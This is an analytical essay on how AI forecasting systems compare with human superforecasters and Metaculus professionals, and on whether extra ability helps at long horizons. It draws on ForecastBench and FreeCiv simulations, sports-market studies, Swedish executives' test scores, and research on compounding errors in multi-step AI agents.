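The top system in July came from Cassi AI. It breaks a question into sub-questions, searches for recent information, filters the results and has several models forecast. Another model then uses their reasoning to produce the final number. The system's overall accuracy did not differ significantly from the superforecasters' (one-sided p = 0.41). If the two were equally accurate, a gap at least as large as the one observed would occur by chance about 41% of the time. Systems from xAI and Google DeepMind also did not differ significantly from the superforecasters, with p-values between 0.14 and 0.16.

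Failing to find a difference does not prove equality, particularly when the margins of error are wide. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges that many of the intervals overlap substantially and that the results are more consistent with parity than with AI superiority. It also reports that Cassi AI's system ranked above the superforecaster median on market questions, the first time an AI system had done so under its own name. This was earlier than the superforecasters had expected. In a survey that Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* discusses, their median forecast was that AI would beat their benchmark by 2028, while the median expert said 2030.

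The human baseline dates from 21 July 2024, when 39 superforecasters answered one set of questions. The institute has compared every later AI system with those forecasts. Current systems have answered none of the same questions, and the institute warns that the statistical link between the two sets grows less reliable with time. It announced a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026, but the results do not seem to be out yet.

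Good Judgment sells superforecasters' forecasts, so it has an interest in how they compare with AI. Its *Not So Fast* points out that the superforecasters on ForecastBench worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas they normally work in teams and revise as news comes in. The company's own projects usually put at least 16 superforecasters on a question, compared with about eight on ForecastBench. These differences are a good reason to doubt that AI has matched the best that organised human forecasters can do. They don't show that the humans would do better than AI if the comparison were repeated, since AI systems have also improved a great deal since 2024.

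Good Judgment's other criticism, made in *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*, is that only a fraction of the questions have resolved, and that these lean towards the shortest horizons and towards dataset questions, where historical data are plentiful. Historical data are also plentiful for some market questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. The article dates from April 2026, before the parity claim, and its headline figures (80.3 for the superforecasters on market questions against 75.8 for the best AI) are out of date. By August, Cassi AI's system had 76.6 on the leaderboard and the superforecasters had 75.6.

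The point about short horizons still holds after the change in ranking, and the dates strengthen it. Cassi AI's leading entry is dated 10 May 2026. If the system made its first forecasts that day, none of its resolved questions could have run for longer than 67 days when the institute announced parity on 16 July. By then, the superforecasters' questions had had two years to resolve. Subtracting the market's error should correct for longer questions being harder, but not for any difference in how easy the market is to beat at different horizons. Dominus checked whether the price level of the humans' questions had made their scores look better and found an effect of only 0.0006 Brier points, but that check measured how close each price was to 0 or 1, not how long each question stayed open.

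The finding that 17 AI submissions rank above the superforecasters on dataset questions is based on an even shorter horizon. It comes from a preliminary leaderboard, which shows systems once 225 of their dataset answers have resolved, typically about ten days after they enter. The institute's stability analysis suggests that these early rankings mostly hold up as more questions resolve, but results from a few weeks are still weak evidence of how well systems forecast years ahead.

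### Forecasting when the market price is in the prompt

Participants see a market price for each market question, taken ten days before the forecast is due. The superforecasters saw one too. A participant can therefore get a decent score by copying the price, and at least one model more or less did. Good Judgment cites the ForecastBench team's finding that the forecasts of GPT-4.5, an older OpenAI model, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompts. It submitted the exact price on 26 of 122 questions.

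Plain language models forecast much better when they are given the price. The institute runs its baseline models twice on the same questions, with and without it. According to Dominus, their median index is 51.5 without the price, barely above the 50 for always answering 0.5, and 68.1 with it. They would have scored 70.9 by submitting the price unchanged, so on balance their adjustments made the forecast worse. These baseline models lack the tools that tournament entries can use, so the comparison is better evidence about bare language models than about a system like Cassi AI's.

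Dominus then tested 527 forecasters, nearly all of them AI systems, against the market. With that many tests, a few forecasters will look better than the market by luck, so the analysis corrects for the number of tests. After the correction, 442 of the 527 did significantly worse than the market and none did significantly better.

The tests use the adjusted score, which is based on the price on the due date. That price is ten days newer and more accurate than the one in the prompt, so Dominus is not quite right to describe the target as the price the forecasters had been given. The newer price is still a fair target for systems that can look up live prices. On the published index, 69 of 273 leaderboard entries score higher than copying the older price would, and 34 score higher than copying the newer one would, before any allowance for luck.

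Only two forecasters come close to passing. Cassi AI's system beat the market by 0.022 Brier points and the superforecasters beat it by 0.017, so their errors were about a sixth smaller than the market's on the questions they forecast. Each result would be significant if taken alone (p = 0.004 and p = 0.017). Dominus argues that this is fair because other people had named these two forecasters before the analysis. I see no problem with that for the superforecasters, who have been the benchmark's reference point since 2024. The argument is weaker for Cassi AI's system, which the institute named because it had just come top on many of the same results.

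Other evidence on this point is limited and somewhat mixed. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), a preprint by the company Vaticinus Research, draws that conclusion from 25 ForecastBench rounds and finds that the superforecasters added far more. It appeared in June, before Cassi AI's entry had joined the main leaderboard. The *Financial Times* compared an AI system, the market and superforecasters on American interest-rate decisions since November 2024. According to Good Judgment, the AI matched the market, and its written reasoning showed that it had relied heavily on market-based trackers. The forecasting company FutureSearch, however, lets its AI bet where it disagrees with the market, and Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports a gain of 6% on $100,000 between June and September 2026, though this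 is one company's result over a short period.

An AI forecast that only matches the public market price gives a planner no advantage over rivals, who can see the same price. Most strategic questions have no market, though, and a cheap forecast as accurate as a market's would be useful for those. A FutureSearch forecast takes ten minutes and costs a few dollars, whereas one from human superforecasters can take a week and cost more than $10,000.

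### Metaculus: bots against professionals

The forecasting platform Metaculus runs a contest that avoids some of ForecastBench's problems, because people and AI systems answer the same questions in the same season. Metaculus entered 173 bots in the spring 2026 contest, which had 297 questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Ten of its paid "Pro" forecasters answered 99 of the questions, and the bots could not see their forecasts. Metaculus then combined the Pros into one team and the ten bots that did best on the other questions into another.

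| Season | Bot team's score against the Pros (0 = equal) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 | not significant (p = 0.94) |

Forecasting bots showed no clear progress for a year, then nearly closed the gap with the Pros. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that four of the ten Pros still beat every individual bot, down from nine in the spring. The overall spring result was nearly a tie, although the Pros did better on 64% of the questions, as many of the bots' wins were by larger margins.

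Good Judgment's *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting* argues that Metaculus Pros, though good, are a different group from superforecasters, and that superforecasting is a team process, so Good Judgment would not accept this as a test against superforecasters. The objection hardly matters for the question of horizons, because the spring questions all resolved between January and May.

The Metaculus Cup is a separate seasonal contest, open to people and bots. In the spring 2026 Cup, the best AI came third. De Neufville, a forecaster who works with Preseen, the company behind that AI, reports the result in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026). A year earlier he had written that the best language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions, but he has since changed his mind. On 5 September an AI won the Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second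 and fifth. Jeffrey Liang, who built the winner, estimates that he spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it.

The Cup's entrants are not necessarily the world's best forecasters, according to Hindustan Times. The Cup's scoring also rewards whoever stays closest to the truth for longest, which probably favours a program that can update its forecasts at any hour. The autumn Cup runs until 1 January 2027, so it has no final result yet.

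### More capable models and worse long forecasts

Measuring how skill changes with the horizon requires forecasts from the same forecasters on the same kind of events at several lead times. Accuracy alone is a poor guide, because almost anyone's forecasts improve as an event approaches and news comes in. Comparing forecasters' accuracy with the market's at each lead time is more informative. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) introduces Prophet Arena, a benchmark that collects forecasts of live market events at several horizons and calculates what someone betting on them would have earned. Its horizons are limited to those of its markets, and few people want to tie up money in a bet for decades.

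Researchers can score long-range forecasts without a long wait if the forecasts are about a simulated world. *Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026) uses ForecastBench-Sim (FBSim), a benchmark built on FreeCiv, an open-source game in which players build rival empires. The researchers let AI players play against each other, froze each game at some turn and gave language models a written report on the state of that world. The models then forecast six quantities, including each empire's treasury, territory and population, at seven horizons.

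The models had to give a range of outcomes as well as yes-or-no probabilities. For each quantity they stated five values, from one they thought the outcome had a 10% chance of falling below (p10) to one it had a 90% chance of falling below (p90). Merrill and colleagues scored these with the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS:

CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1[z ≥ y])² dz

F(z) is the stated probability that the outcome will be at most z, and y is the actual outcome. The bracketed term is 1 if z is at least y and 0 otherwise. For any one threshold z the expression is a Brier score, so the CRPS adds up the Brier scores for every threshold, and a lower total is better.

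Across 28 models, the more capable ones tended to forecast more accurately at the shortest horizon, with a rank correlation of +0.67 between general capability and accuracy. At the longest horizon they tended to be less accurate (−0.42), though the 95% interval, −0.72 to −0.02, only just excludes zero. On yes-or-no questions about the same worlds, the more capable models still did better (+0.45).

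The errors were mostly in the p90 values. More capable models detected growth sooner and raised their upper estimates, while their p10 values hardly changed. When growth stopped, the upper estimates were far too high. Yes-or-no questions about a moderate threshold barely reveal this error, since a forecaster who expects a million and one who expects five thousand would both answer "yes" to "more than two thousand?".

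The usual penalty for a p90 forecast is 0.1 times the distance between forecast and outcome if the outcome is lower, and 0.9 times the distance if it is higher. Suppose an epidemic will either end at 1,000 cases or grow to 1,000,000. A bold forecaster gives a p90 of 1,000,000 and a cautious one gives 5,000. If the epidemic ends at 1,000 cases, the bold forecaster's penalty is 99,900 and the cautious one's is 400. If it grows to 1,000,000, the bold forecaster's penalty is zero and the cautious one's is 895,500. The bold forecast has the lower expected penalty only if the chance of 1,000,000 cases is more than 10%.

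Whether the capable models made a mistake therefore depends on how often such growth continues, and the choice of test cases can settle that in advance. Merrill and colleagues ran the comparison on several other sets of data:

| Series | How far ahead | Correlation of capability with accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated epidemics that an intervention ends | up to 210 steps | −0.62 |
| Straight-line growth with similar crashes | up to 210 steps | +0.61 |
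| Measles in American states, 1928–1962 | 20 weeks | −0.41 |
| COVID-19 in 60 countries | 30 to 210 days | −0.54 |
| House prices in 19 American cities from the end of 2005 | 36 months | −0.67 |
| Prices in 12 hyperinflations | 12 to 48 months | −0.59 |

The researchers acknowledge that they picked the COVID-19, housing and hyperinflation series because the growth had ended. Even a forecaster who had given continued growth the right probability in 2005 would look bad on a sample made up of crashes. The measles data and the FreeCiv games are better evidence because the researchers didn't select them for collapse. The measles data include all 1,339 usable state-seasons, whether severe or mild, and the effect still appears.

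The effect seems to come from growth that speeds up and may suddenly stop, not from long forecasts in general. It reversed for straight-line growth, even with crashes, and the researchers found no sign of it in influenza, where outbreaks overshoot much less. Within FreeCiv, the correlation was positive for the number of technologies, which can't fall, and for the overall score. It was negative for the other four quantities but individually significant only for the treasury, which dropped by more than 40% from its peak in 91% of the games.

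The main tests on real data were also unusual in that the models saw only unlabelled numbers and used minimal reasoning. Telling them that the numbers were COVID-19 cases in a named country turned the correlation positive, though they may have remembered how the pandemic went. Labelling the hyperinflation data made no difference, even though the models recognised the crisis in 46 of 48 checks. When forecasting Brazilian prices from the 1980s, Claude Opus 4.6 noted that a currency reform might stabilise them but still followed the trend, and its median forecasts were about seven million times too high.

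In at least one field, AI progress, being too cautious about growth has been a worse error than overestimating it. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* observes that top forecasters, human and AI, have underestimated AI progress year after year. Their usual method of starting from historical frequencies and adjusting slightly has done worse there than extrapolating the trend. A strategist has to judge whether a given case calls for caution or extrapolation, and FBSim suggests that general capability doesn't reliably make a system good at this.

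### Forecasts over several years

Almost no evidence exists on how well AI systems forecast several years ahead. The housing and hyperinflation tests extend to three and four years, but they are retrospective and cover only selected crashes. ForecastBench has ten-year questions, but those from its July 2024 round won't resolve until 2034. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI company Mantic, thinks human judgement still has an edge over periods of years, according to Hindustan Times. The newspaper adds that competent AI forecasters haven't existed long enough for a rigorous test.

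Waiting to see whether long-range forecasts come true is of limited help, because a five-year forecast made by a current system in 2026 can't be scored until 2031, when the system will be long out of date. Testing an AI on events that have already happened is faster, but a model that has read about the events can remember them. Astral Codex Ten describes the ideal experiment as one that removes all knowledge of modern events from an AI before it forecasts them. Training a model only on old texts would come close, but there is much less old text, so the model would probably be weaker than the ones people want to know about.

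To choose between courses of action, a strategist also needs conditional forecasts of what would happen under each one, which the leaderboards mostly leave out. According to Astral Codex Ten, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions in about late 2025, and the systems did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. A year later, experts at the institute thought AI was still behind top superforecasters at conditional forecasting. They are now using FreeCiv to study it, because a researcher can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what difference it makes.

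## What extra ability adds as the horizon lengthens

By the summer of 2026, the best AI forecasters had roughly caught up with the best people on questions that resolve within weeks or months. The argument's second premise is that even if AI forecasters keep improving, the extra ability will add little at long horizons, so a far better mind would plan the next decade about as well as a capable human.

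### Where the gain peaks

Barak and Edelman illustrate the premise by sketching how much ability the best possible forecast requires at each horizon. The required ability rises at first, because more distant events are harder to work out. It then falls once nobody can beat a simple rule, because following one takes only modest skill.

A reader who commented on the essay disagreed about what peaks. The reader argued that forecasting as well as possible usually keeps getting harder as the horizon lengthens, because even very chaotic systems tend to have some structure that isn't obvious, and finding a good rule of thumb takes skill. The benefit of being more able, however, is largest somewhere in the middle. At short range, a good forecaster and a mediocre one both do well. At very long range, the best possible forecast is barely better than a guess, so the two can't be far apart even if neither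 is close to the best.

In an invented example, two forecasters' errors double every period until they reach 1, the error of someone who knows nothing. The better forecaster starts with an error of 0.001 and the other with 0.016.

| Periods ahead | Better forecaster's error | Other forecaster's error | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.016 | 0.015 |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.064 | 0.060 |
| 4 | 0.016 | 0.256 | 0.240 |
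| 6 | 0.064 | 1 | 0.936 |
| 8 | 0.256 | 1 | 0.744 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The better forecaster is four doublings ahead, because 0.016 is 2⁴ times 0.001. That lead hardly matters at the start. After six periods, only the better forecaster still has a useful forecast, and after ten, neither does, so the lead no longer helps.

The zero in the last row applies only to these two forecasters. A third forecaster who started with an error 16 times smaller than the better one's would still have an error of only 0.064 after ten periods, and would keep some advantage until the fourteenth. So if two good human forecasters do equally badly ten years ahead, another forecaster might still do better, unless the error they share is irreducible uncertainty.

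The length of a period also matters. The gain from extra ability peaks within a week if errors double every day, but after about six years if they double every year, which is well within the range of a corporate strategy. So the premise could be right about the shape of the curve, and the gain could still be largest at the horizons strategists care about. A forecast's value also depends on the decision it informs, so a small improvement in accuracy on a decision about a new factory may be worth more than a large one on next week's sales.

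### What markets add to simple models

It is hard to tell from forecasters' results how much better anyone could do. As Scott Alexander explains in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, even a perfect hit rate is unimpressive if the questions were as easy as whether the sun will rise tomorrow, so one can only compare forecasters with each other. That comparison shows which forecaster is best, but not how close they are to the best possible accuracy.

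Daniel Reeves, who writes the newsletter AGI Friday, thinks the best forecasters are already close. He bases this on a study he did with colleagues at Yahoo, when prediction markets were new and expected to transform decision-making. *Prediction Without Markets* (Goel, Reeves and colleagues, 2010) compared these markets with very simple statistical models on more than 7,000 American football games, nearly 20,000 baseball games and the opening weekends of 97 films.

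Their football model starts from 0.58, the historical share of games that the home team wins, and adds half the difference between the two teams' recent winning rates. If the home team has won 12 of its last 16 games and the visitors have won 4, the model gives the home team a probability of

0.58 + (0.75 − 0.25)/2 = 0.83

The model for games does not include injuries, weather or tactics. The film model uses only the number of screens a film opens on and the number of web searches for it in the week before. The baseline assumes the usual home advantage for every game and the average revenue for every film. The errors below are root mean squared errors, which for probabilities are the square root of the Brier score.

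| What they forecast | Baseline | Simple model | Market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Football, final margin in points | 14.5 | 13.7 | 13.3 |
| Baseball, probability of a home win | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Films, logarithm of opening revenue | 1.90 | 0.69 | 0.65 |

The simple model's error was about 3% larger than the market's for football and 6% larger for films. For films, the market's error of 0.65 means a typical miss by a factor of about 1.9, and the model's 0.69 means a factor of about 2.0. For baseball the two errors were the same to two decimal places, even though the sport has its own field of statistics. Goel and colleagues also tried to improve the football market's forecasts by correcting them for which teams were playing, but the error stayed at 13.3 points.

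These results are good evidence that the returns to information can diminish quickly, since two or three numbers were enough to forecast nearly as well as a market. They don't show whether this changes with the horizon, because the film study only includes market forecasts from the day before release. A market's narrow lead over a simple model also doesn't rule out a forecaster much better than the market.

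### Reeves and Alexander on the ceiling

In *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting* (AGI Friday, July 2026), Reeves thinks, more broadly, that most predictions people care about are roughly as hard as predicting next month's weather. He expects AI to become only slightly superhuman at forecasting. In a footnote, he limits this to the next couple of years and says it may not hold for an actual superintelligence.

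Reeves does not share Barak and Edelman's conclusion. He expects AI to eventually become wildly superhuman at most things, but not at forecasting. He compares forecasting to Candy Land, a children's board game of pure luck, where failing to outplay people is not evidence about a player's intelligence. A low ceiling on forecasting supports the argument about strategy only if strategy depends mostly on forecasting.

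Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*. He is about 70% confident that AI will go far beyond the top human forecasters, and gives 30% to a plateau at or slightly above their level. His main objection to the 2010 study is that sports leagues deliberately make games hard to predict. They cap salaries and share out new talent so that teams are evenly matched, since nobody would watch if the winner were obvious. Even a large advance in forecasting then looks small. Knowing how good the two teams are reduces the football error by 0.8 points, and the market reduces it by another 0.4, which is half as much. (Alexander calls these percentage points, but they are points on the scoreboard.)

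Goel and colleagues anticipated this objection and repeated the football comparison using only games between a team with a winning record and one with a losing record, which were 37% of the total. The baseline's error rose to 15.1 points, but the simple model's was 13.5, still within 4% of the two betting markets, at 13.0 and 13.2. The result was similar for films, whose makers are not trying to keep revenue uncertain.

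Alexander isn't convinced, because forecasters do much better on geopolitics than on sport. Sports markets beat a constant forecast of 50% by 0.04 Brier points, while Metaculus's Pro forecasters beat it by 0.13. He concludes that the Pro forecasters have already removed three times as much uncertainty as the sports results suggest is possible.

This comparison is weaker than it looks. If 90% of the questions in a set resolve "no", always answering 10% beats the 50% rule by 0.16. Alexander's own example of an easy question, whether the United States will bomb Canada in the next month, is this kind of question. Easy questions make geopolitics more predictable than football on average, but they don't show how much better than the professionals a forecaster could be.

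Alexander's better argument concerns questions that are hard mainly because people lack understanding, such as whether AI will take most human jobs by 2050. Somebody who really understood AI might know whether current methods will keep improving, and somebody who really understood economics might know whether cheap AI labour would replace human work or make it more valuable. He thinks such a question might have almost no irreducible uncertainty, even though it concerns events more than two decades away. That is speculative, and the answer presumably also depends on laws that nobody has written yet. But premise 2 holds only if such questions are rare among those that matter for strategy, and neither side has shown how common they are.

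### From 50% to 54%, or to 62%

Alexander also estimates how good the best possible forecaster could be. He uses a scale on which an average person scores 0, professional superforecasters about 35 and a perfect forecaster about 100. The best human team, Samotsvety, scores between 40 and 50. He then makes three different guesses about the distance from the best humans to the ceiling:

| Assumed gap between the best humans and the best possible AI | Ceiling | Average forecast on events that happen, where the market says 50% |
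|---|---|---|
| Like that between simple models and markets in 2010 | 56 | 54% |
| Like that between professional superforecasters and Samotsvety | 65 | 56% |
| Like that between top chess players and perfect play | 85 | 62% |

For the first row, he converts the 3–6% differences of the 2010 study into Brier scores and then into his scale. For the second, he starts from Samotsvety's own track record, which suggests a score of 50, 15 above the professionals, and adds another 15 to get 65.

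The chess estimate relies on handicaps. When a computer first beat the human champion in 1997, a one-pawn handicap was enough to put humans ahead. Computers can now give away about 2.4 pawns, which Alexander rounds up to three because they may still be improving. He estimates that three pawns are worth about three times the gap between the world champion and an average grandmaster. By analogy, he places the forecasting ceiling above the best humans by about three times the gap between the professionals and Samotsvety.

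Small changes to the inputs make a large difference. One reviewer told Alexander that Samotsvety would score closer to 40 in messier real-world conditions. With that score, the second row falls from 65 to 45 and the chess row from 85 to 55. (A score of 50 actually gives 95 for chess, so his 85 is already loosely rounded.) Alexander calls the calculation napkin maths, says he relied increasingly on AI for it, and adds that the true gain could be "some totally different amount" if AI turns out much better or worse than past technologies.

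The percentages in the last column are easy to underestimate. An average of 54% on events that happen includes cases where the forecaster leaned the wrong way. Suppose a well-calibrated forecaster looks at questions where the market says 50%, and gives half of them a probability of 0.5 + s and the other half 0.5 − s. Among the events that happen, the average forecast is

(0.5 + s)² + (0.5 − s)² = 0.5 + 2s²

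An average of 54% therefore requires s to be about 0.14, which means the forecaster can divide apparent coin flips into one group with a 64% chance and another with a 36% chance. An average of 62% requires groups of roughly 75% and 25%. The Brier score improves by s², which is 0.02 at the low end of Alexander's range and 0.06 at the high end. The two forecasters that beat the market on ForecastBench did so by about 0.02, though on questions with a wide range of prices.

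On these figures, Reeves's "slightly superhuman" and the bottom of Alexander's range could describe the same forecaster. The two also disagree about how useful that forecaster would be. Goel and colleagues doubted that differences of a few percent would matter in politics or business, where important outcomes are infrequent and a forecast is only one part of a decision. They accepted that small differences can add up for someone who trades constantly. Alexander is more optimistic in Astral Codex Ten, partly because people often consult a market to learn whether a chance is closer to 55% or 75%. He adds that a better forecaster might also notice dangers nobody had thought to ask about, such as a new pandemic. A score on prepared questions doesn't measure that ability.

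None of Alexander's three estimates accounts for the length of the horizon. They are based on Metaculus contests that run for a few months, on sport and film, and on chess. At best, they are a guess at how much extra ability helps over months. Showing how that gain changes over ten years would take a separate argument.

### The test scores of Swedish leaders

Barak and Edelman's other main evidence for premise 2 is about people who already make long-range decisions. It comes from *Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017), which matched Swedish men's army test results with their later occupations. The army tested about 90% of the men born between 1951 and 1980, nearly all at 18 or 19. A written test measured problem-solving and other reasoning, and psychologists interviewed those who scored average or above to judge their leadership potential.

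| Occupation | Cognitive score | Leadership score |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 7.4 | 6.5 |
| Academic economists | 7.0 | 5.9 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 6.5 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 6.8 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 6.2 | 6.4 |
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 5.8 | 6.1 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 6.6 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 6.4 |

Both scores run from 1 to 9. A 5 covers the middle fifth of the men tested, and each further point is half a standard deviation.

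Barak and Edelman think AI's key advantage would be processing a lot of information quickly, an ability that IQ-type tests roughly measure in people. They argue that if this ability were the key to leading companies or countries, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of scores. The chief executives of large firms averaged 6.7, which is only about 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, or roughly in the top fifth.

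The top 0.1% is an unreasonable standard because there aren't enough such people. *Are CEOs born leaders?*, by Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer, used the same kind of army records for 1.3 million men, of whom the top 0.1% is 1,300. Dal Bó and colleagues counted 1,470 chief executives of firms with at least 250 employees. Almost every man in the top 0.1% would have had to run one of these firms, leaving hardly any for medicine or mathematics.

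A job that requires several qualities will also go to people who are less extreme on each of them. Suppose that a position goes to the top 0.1% on the sum of k equally important and unrelated traits. Their average on the sum is about 3.4 standard deviations above the mean, but on any single trait it is only

3.4 / √k

With nine traits this comes to about 1.1. We would therefore expect even very strict selection to produce only a moderately high average on one trait. The army data show the same pattern. According to Adams and colleagues, the median chief executive of a large company is in the top 17% for cognitive ability, but in the top 5% for a weighted combination of cognitive ability, non-cognitive ability and height.

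Barak and Edelman could reply that this is their point, since if intelligence is only one of many ingredients, a lot more of it may not help much. That seems fair for human candidates but is less clear for AI, because the army's leadership score covers traits such as perseverance, focus and tolerance of stress, and there is no obvious reason an AI would have to be short of those.

Another problem with comparing doctors with chief executives is that medical schools select largely on grades, so doctors' high scores partly reflect the entrance requirements. Comparing leaders with other leaders is more informative, and their scores rise with the size of the job. The chief executives' average rises from 5.8 in the smallest firms to 6.7 in the largest. Unsuccessful candidates for municipal councils averaged 5.5, councillors 5.9, mayors 6.2 and members of parliament 6.4. If cognitive ability became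 less useful as decisions grew larger and took longer to show results, one might expect scores to fall. But boards and parties may simply prefer clever candidates, whether or not they perform better.

Adams and colleagues also found that pay and firm size rose almost linearly with the traits, with no sign that the benefit tapers off at the top of the human range. But the relation is loose, and the three traits account for only about a tenth of the pay premium of large-firm chief executives. For every large-firm chief executive, there were more than 100 male managers who had a better combination of traits than the median large-firm chief executive but did not run a large company during the seven years studied.

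### How much a chief executive changes

Premise 2 is about how well people do a job, but test scores by occupation only show who gets it. To study performance, economists have followed executives who move between companies. If investment or profitability shifts in the same direction wherever a particular executive goes, that person is probably part of the cause. This approach can also address one of Barak and Edelman's examples, Steve Jobs, who did far better at Apple than at NeXT, another computer company he led. Studying many careers together might show whether leadership skill transfers between firms, which a single career can't.

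Adams and colleagues cite several studies that find chief executives make a difference, including one by Bertrand and Schoar (2003) that used this method. A weakness of the method is that boards often replace a chief executive because they already want a change of direction, so the newcomer may get credit for the board's decision. Adams and colleagues cite a critique of the method by Fee, Hadlock and Pierce (2013). They also cite a model by Gabaix and Landier (2008), in which a company that hires a much higher-ranked executive at no extra cost performs only slightly better.

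The result most favourable to premise 2 comes from Adams and colleagues' sample of chief executives who switched firms. The army scores explained even less of the differences in firms' policies and performance than of the differences in pay. So individual leaders seem to matter somewhat, but cognitive ability at 18 is a very poor predictor of which ones will do well. The prediction may be poor partly because the nine-point scale is crude and decades separate the test from the job.

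Barak and Edelman also argue, in a footnote, that companies pay chief executives so much that they would surely hire cleverer ones if it improved results. But this assumes that boards can recognise what improves results, which fits badly with Barak and Edelman's own view that long-term strategies are hard to judge even in hindsight. If they are right, boards get very little feedback on which qualities make a good strategist, so their hiring decisions are poor evidence of what those qualities are.

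### Beyond the human range

Even excellent data on human executives wouldn't show what happens far outside the human range. Barak and Edelman try to get around this with an argument from history. They credit the scientific revolution with a 10,000-fold increase in economic output, achieved with much the same brains that hunter-gatherers had. They argue that Newton got further than Archimedes because he could build on more earlier work, not because he was smarter. One commenter objected that only the resources changed in this history, while human intelligence stayed fixed. The history shows that books, instruments and institutions have enormous returns, but it can't show what more intelligence would have added.

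The differences between chess grandmasters in 1990 gave no indication of how much better play could get. By Alexander's estimate, about one pawn separates an average grandmaster from the world champion, and computers have since gone at least 2.4 pawns beyond the champion. Forecasting American football seems to leave much less room for improvement. Gamblers in Nevada bet more than $1.1 billion on the sport in 2008, so better forecasts could have earned a lot of money, yet the market remained only slightly more accurate than a formula with three parameters.

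How much extra ability can improve results depends on how much of the remaining error is due to chance. Chance matters more in football, where a single dropped ball can decide a game, than in chess, which has no dice. Comparisons between people don't reveal how much of the error is chance, and no one has a good estimate of it for a company's ten-year plan. The Swedish data do support a more limited expectation, that an AI only as clever as a top-scoring doctor would not, for that reason alone, be a much better chief executive than the people who have the job now.

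## How errors build up in plans of many steps

Even a perfect strategy fails if whoever carries it out makes too many mistakes. The argument's third premise, that skill at checkable tasks does not carry over to strategy, might therefore hold for a mundane reason. An AI agent (an AI system that acts over many steps, using tools and observing the results) could be reliable at each step and still make a mistake somewhere in a plan of thousands of steps.

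### When nobody repairs a mistake

Suppose that each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, and that a single failure ruins the plan. The chance of completing n steps is then pⁿ. The number of steps an agent can complete at a success rate s is

n = ln(s) / ln(p)

| Success per step | Steps completed at 50% | Steps completed at 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 |
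| 99.9% | 693 | 223 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 |

If each step of a plan succeeds independently with probability p, and errors are rare, a plan of about 0.69/(1 − p) steps has a 50% chance of success. Halving the error rate therefore doubles the number of steps a plan can have at that chance of success. Raising p from 99% to 99.9%, a gain of less than one percentage point, makes that number about ten times as large.

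Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use this formula to explain how AI progress can look slow and fast at the same time. If an AI's accuracy on single steps rises from 99% to 99.5% and then to 99.75%, the second gain is smaller than the first, but each one doubles the length of task the AI can finish. The computer scientist Yann LeCun made similar assumptions in a 2023 talk, but drew the more pessimistic conclusion that errors doom language models that write one word after another.

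Both conclusions assume that nobody repairs a mistake, which is clearly false for companies. If a company's ten-year plan involved 5,000 decisions, each right 99.9% of the time, and any wrong decision were fatal, the plan would succeed 0.7% of the time. Companies survive thousands of bad decisions because most do limited damage and people notice and fix many of them. In the formula, an agent that gets 99% of steps right and repairs nine in ten of its errors does as well as one that gets 99.9% right, so it can complete 693 steps instead of 69. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* attributes much of the growth in METR's task time horizons to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes.

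An agent can only repair a mistake it notices, so high repair rates in software don't imply high repair rates in strategy, where a mistake may stay hidden for years.

### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

The formula also assumes that p stays the same throughout the task. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task so simple that neither planning nor missing knowledge could explain a failure. They gave language models a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total.

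All but the smallest models got the first turn right almost every time. But when the models had to answer without writing out any reasoning, even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. If its accuracy were constant, that would mean less than about 95.5% per turn, well below its near-perfect accuracy on the first turn.

Accuracy fell as the task went on. This may have been because the conversation was getting longer, because it contained more and more of the model's own wrong answers, or both. Language models learn largely by predicting how a text continues, so a text full of errors might lead them to produce more. To separate the two effects, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the conversation so that a chosen share of the earlier answers was wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Models with more than 200 billion parameters still answered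 almost perfectly when the history had no errors, but their accuracy fell as the share of errors rose.

Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. It is a compounding error, one that grows because each step starts from the mistakes of earlier steps. The formula above doesn't include this effect, since its errors only accumulate. Larger models performed better in long conversations but were no less prone to self-conditioning.

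Earlier mistakes seem to have little effect on models that reason before answering. Qwen3 models trained to do so were as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong as when every one was right. Their written reasoning did not refer back to those answers. Deleting old turns from the conversation helped the models that don't reason first, but asking them to check their own answers helped only partly.

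Most leading models now reason before answering, so self-conditioning is probably a smaller problem for them than for the models in the first experiments. This is an extrapolation, because the direct test of reasoning models covered only the Qwen3 family. Sinha and colleagues also found self-conditioning in agents doing more realistic tasks, such as shopping on a simulated website.

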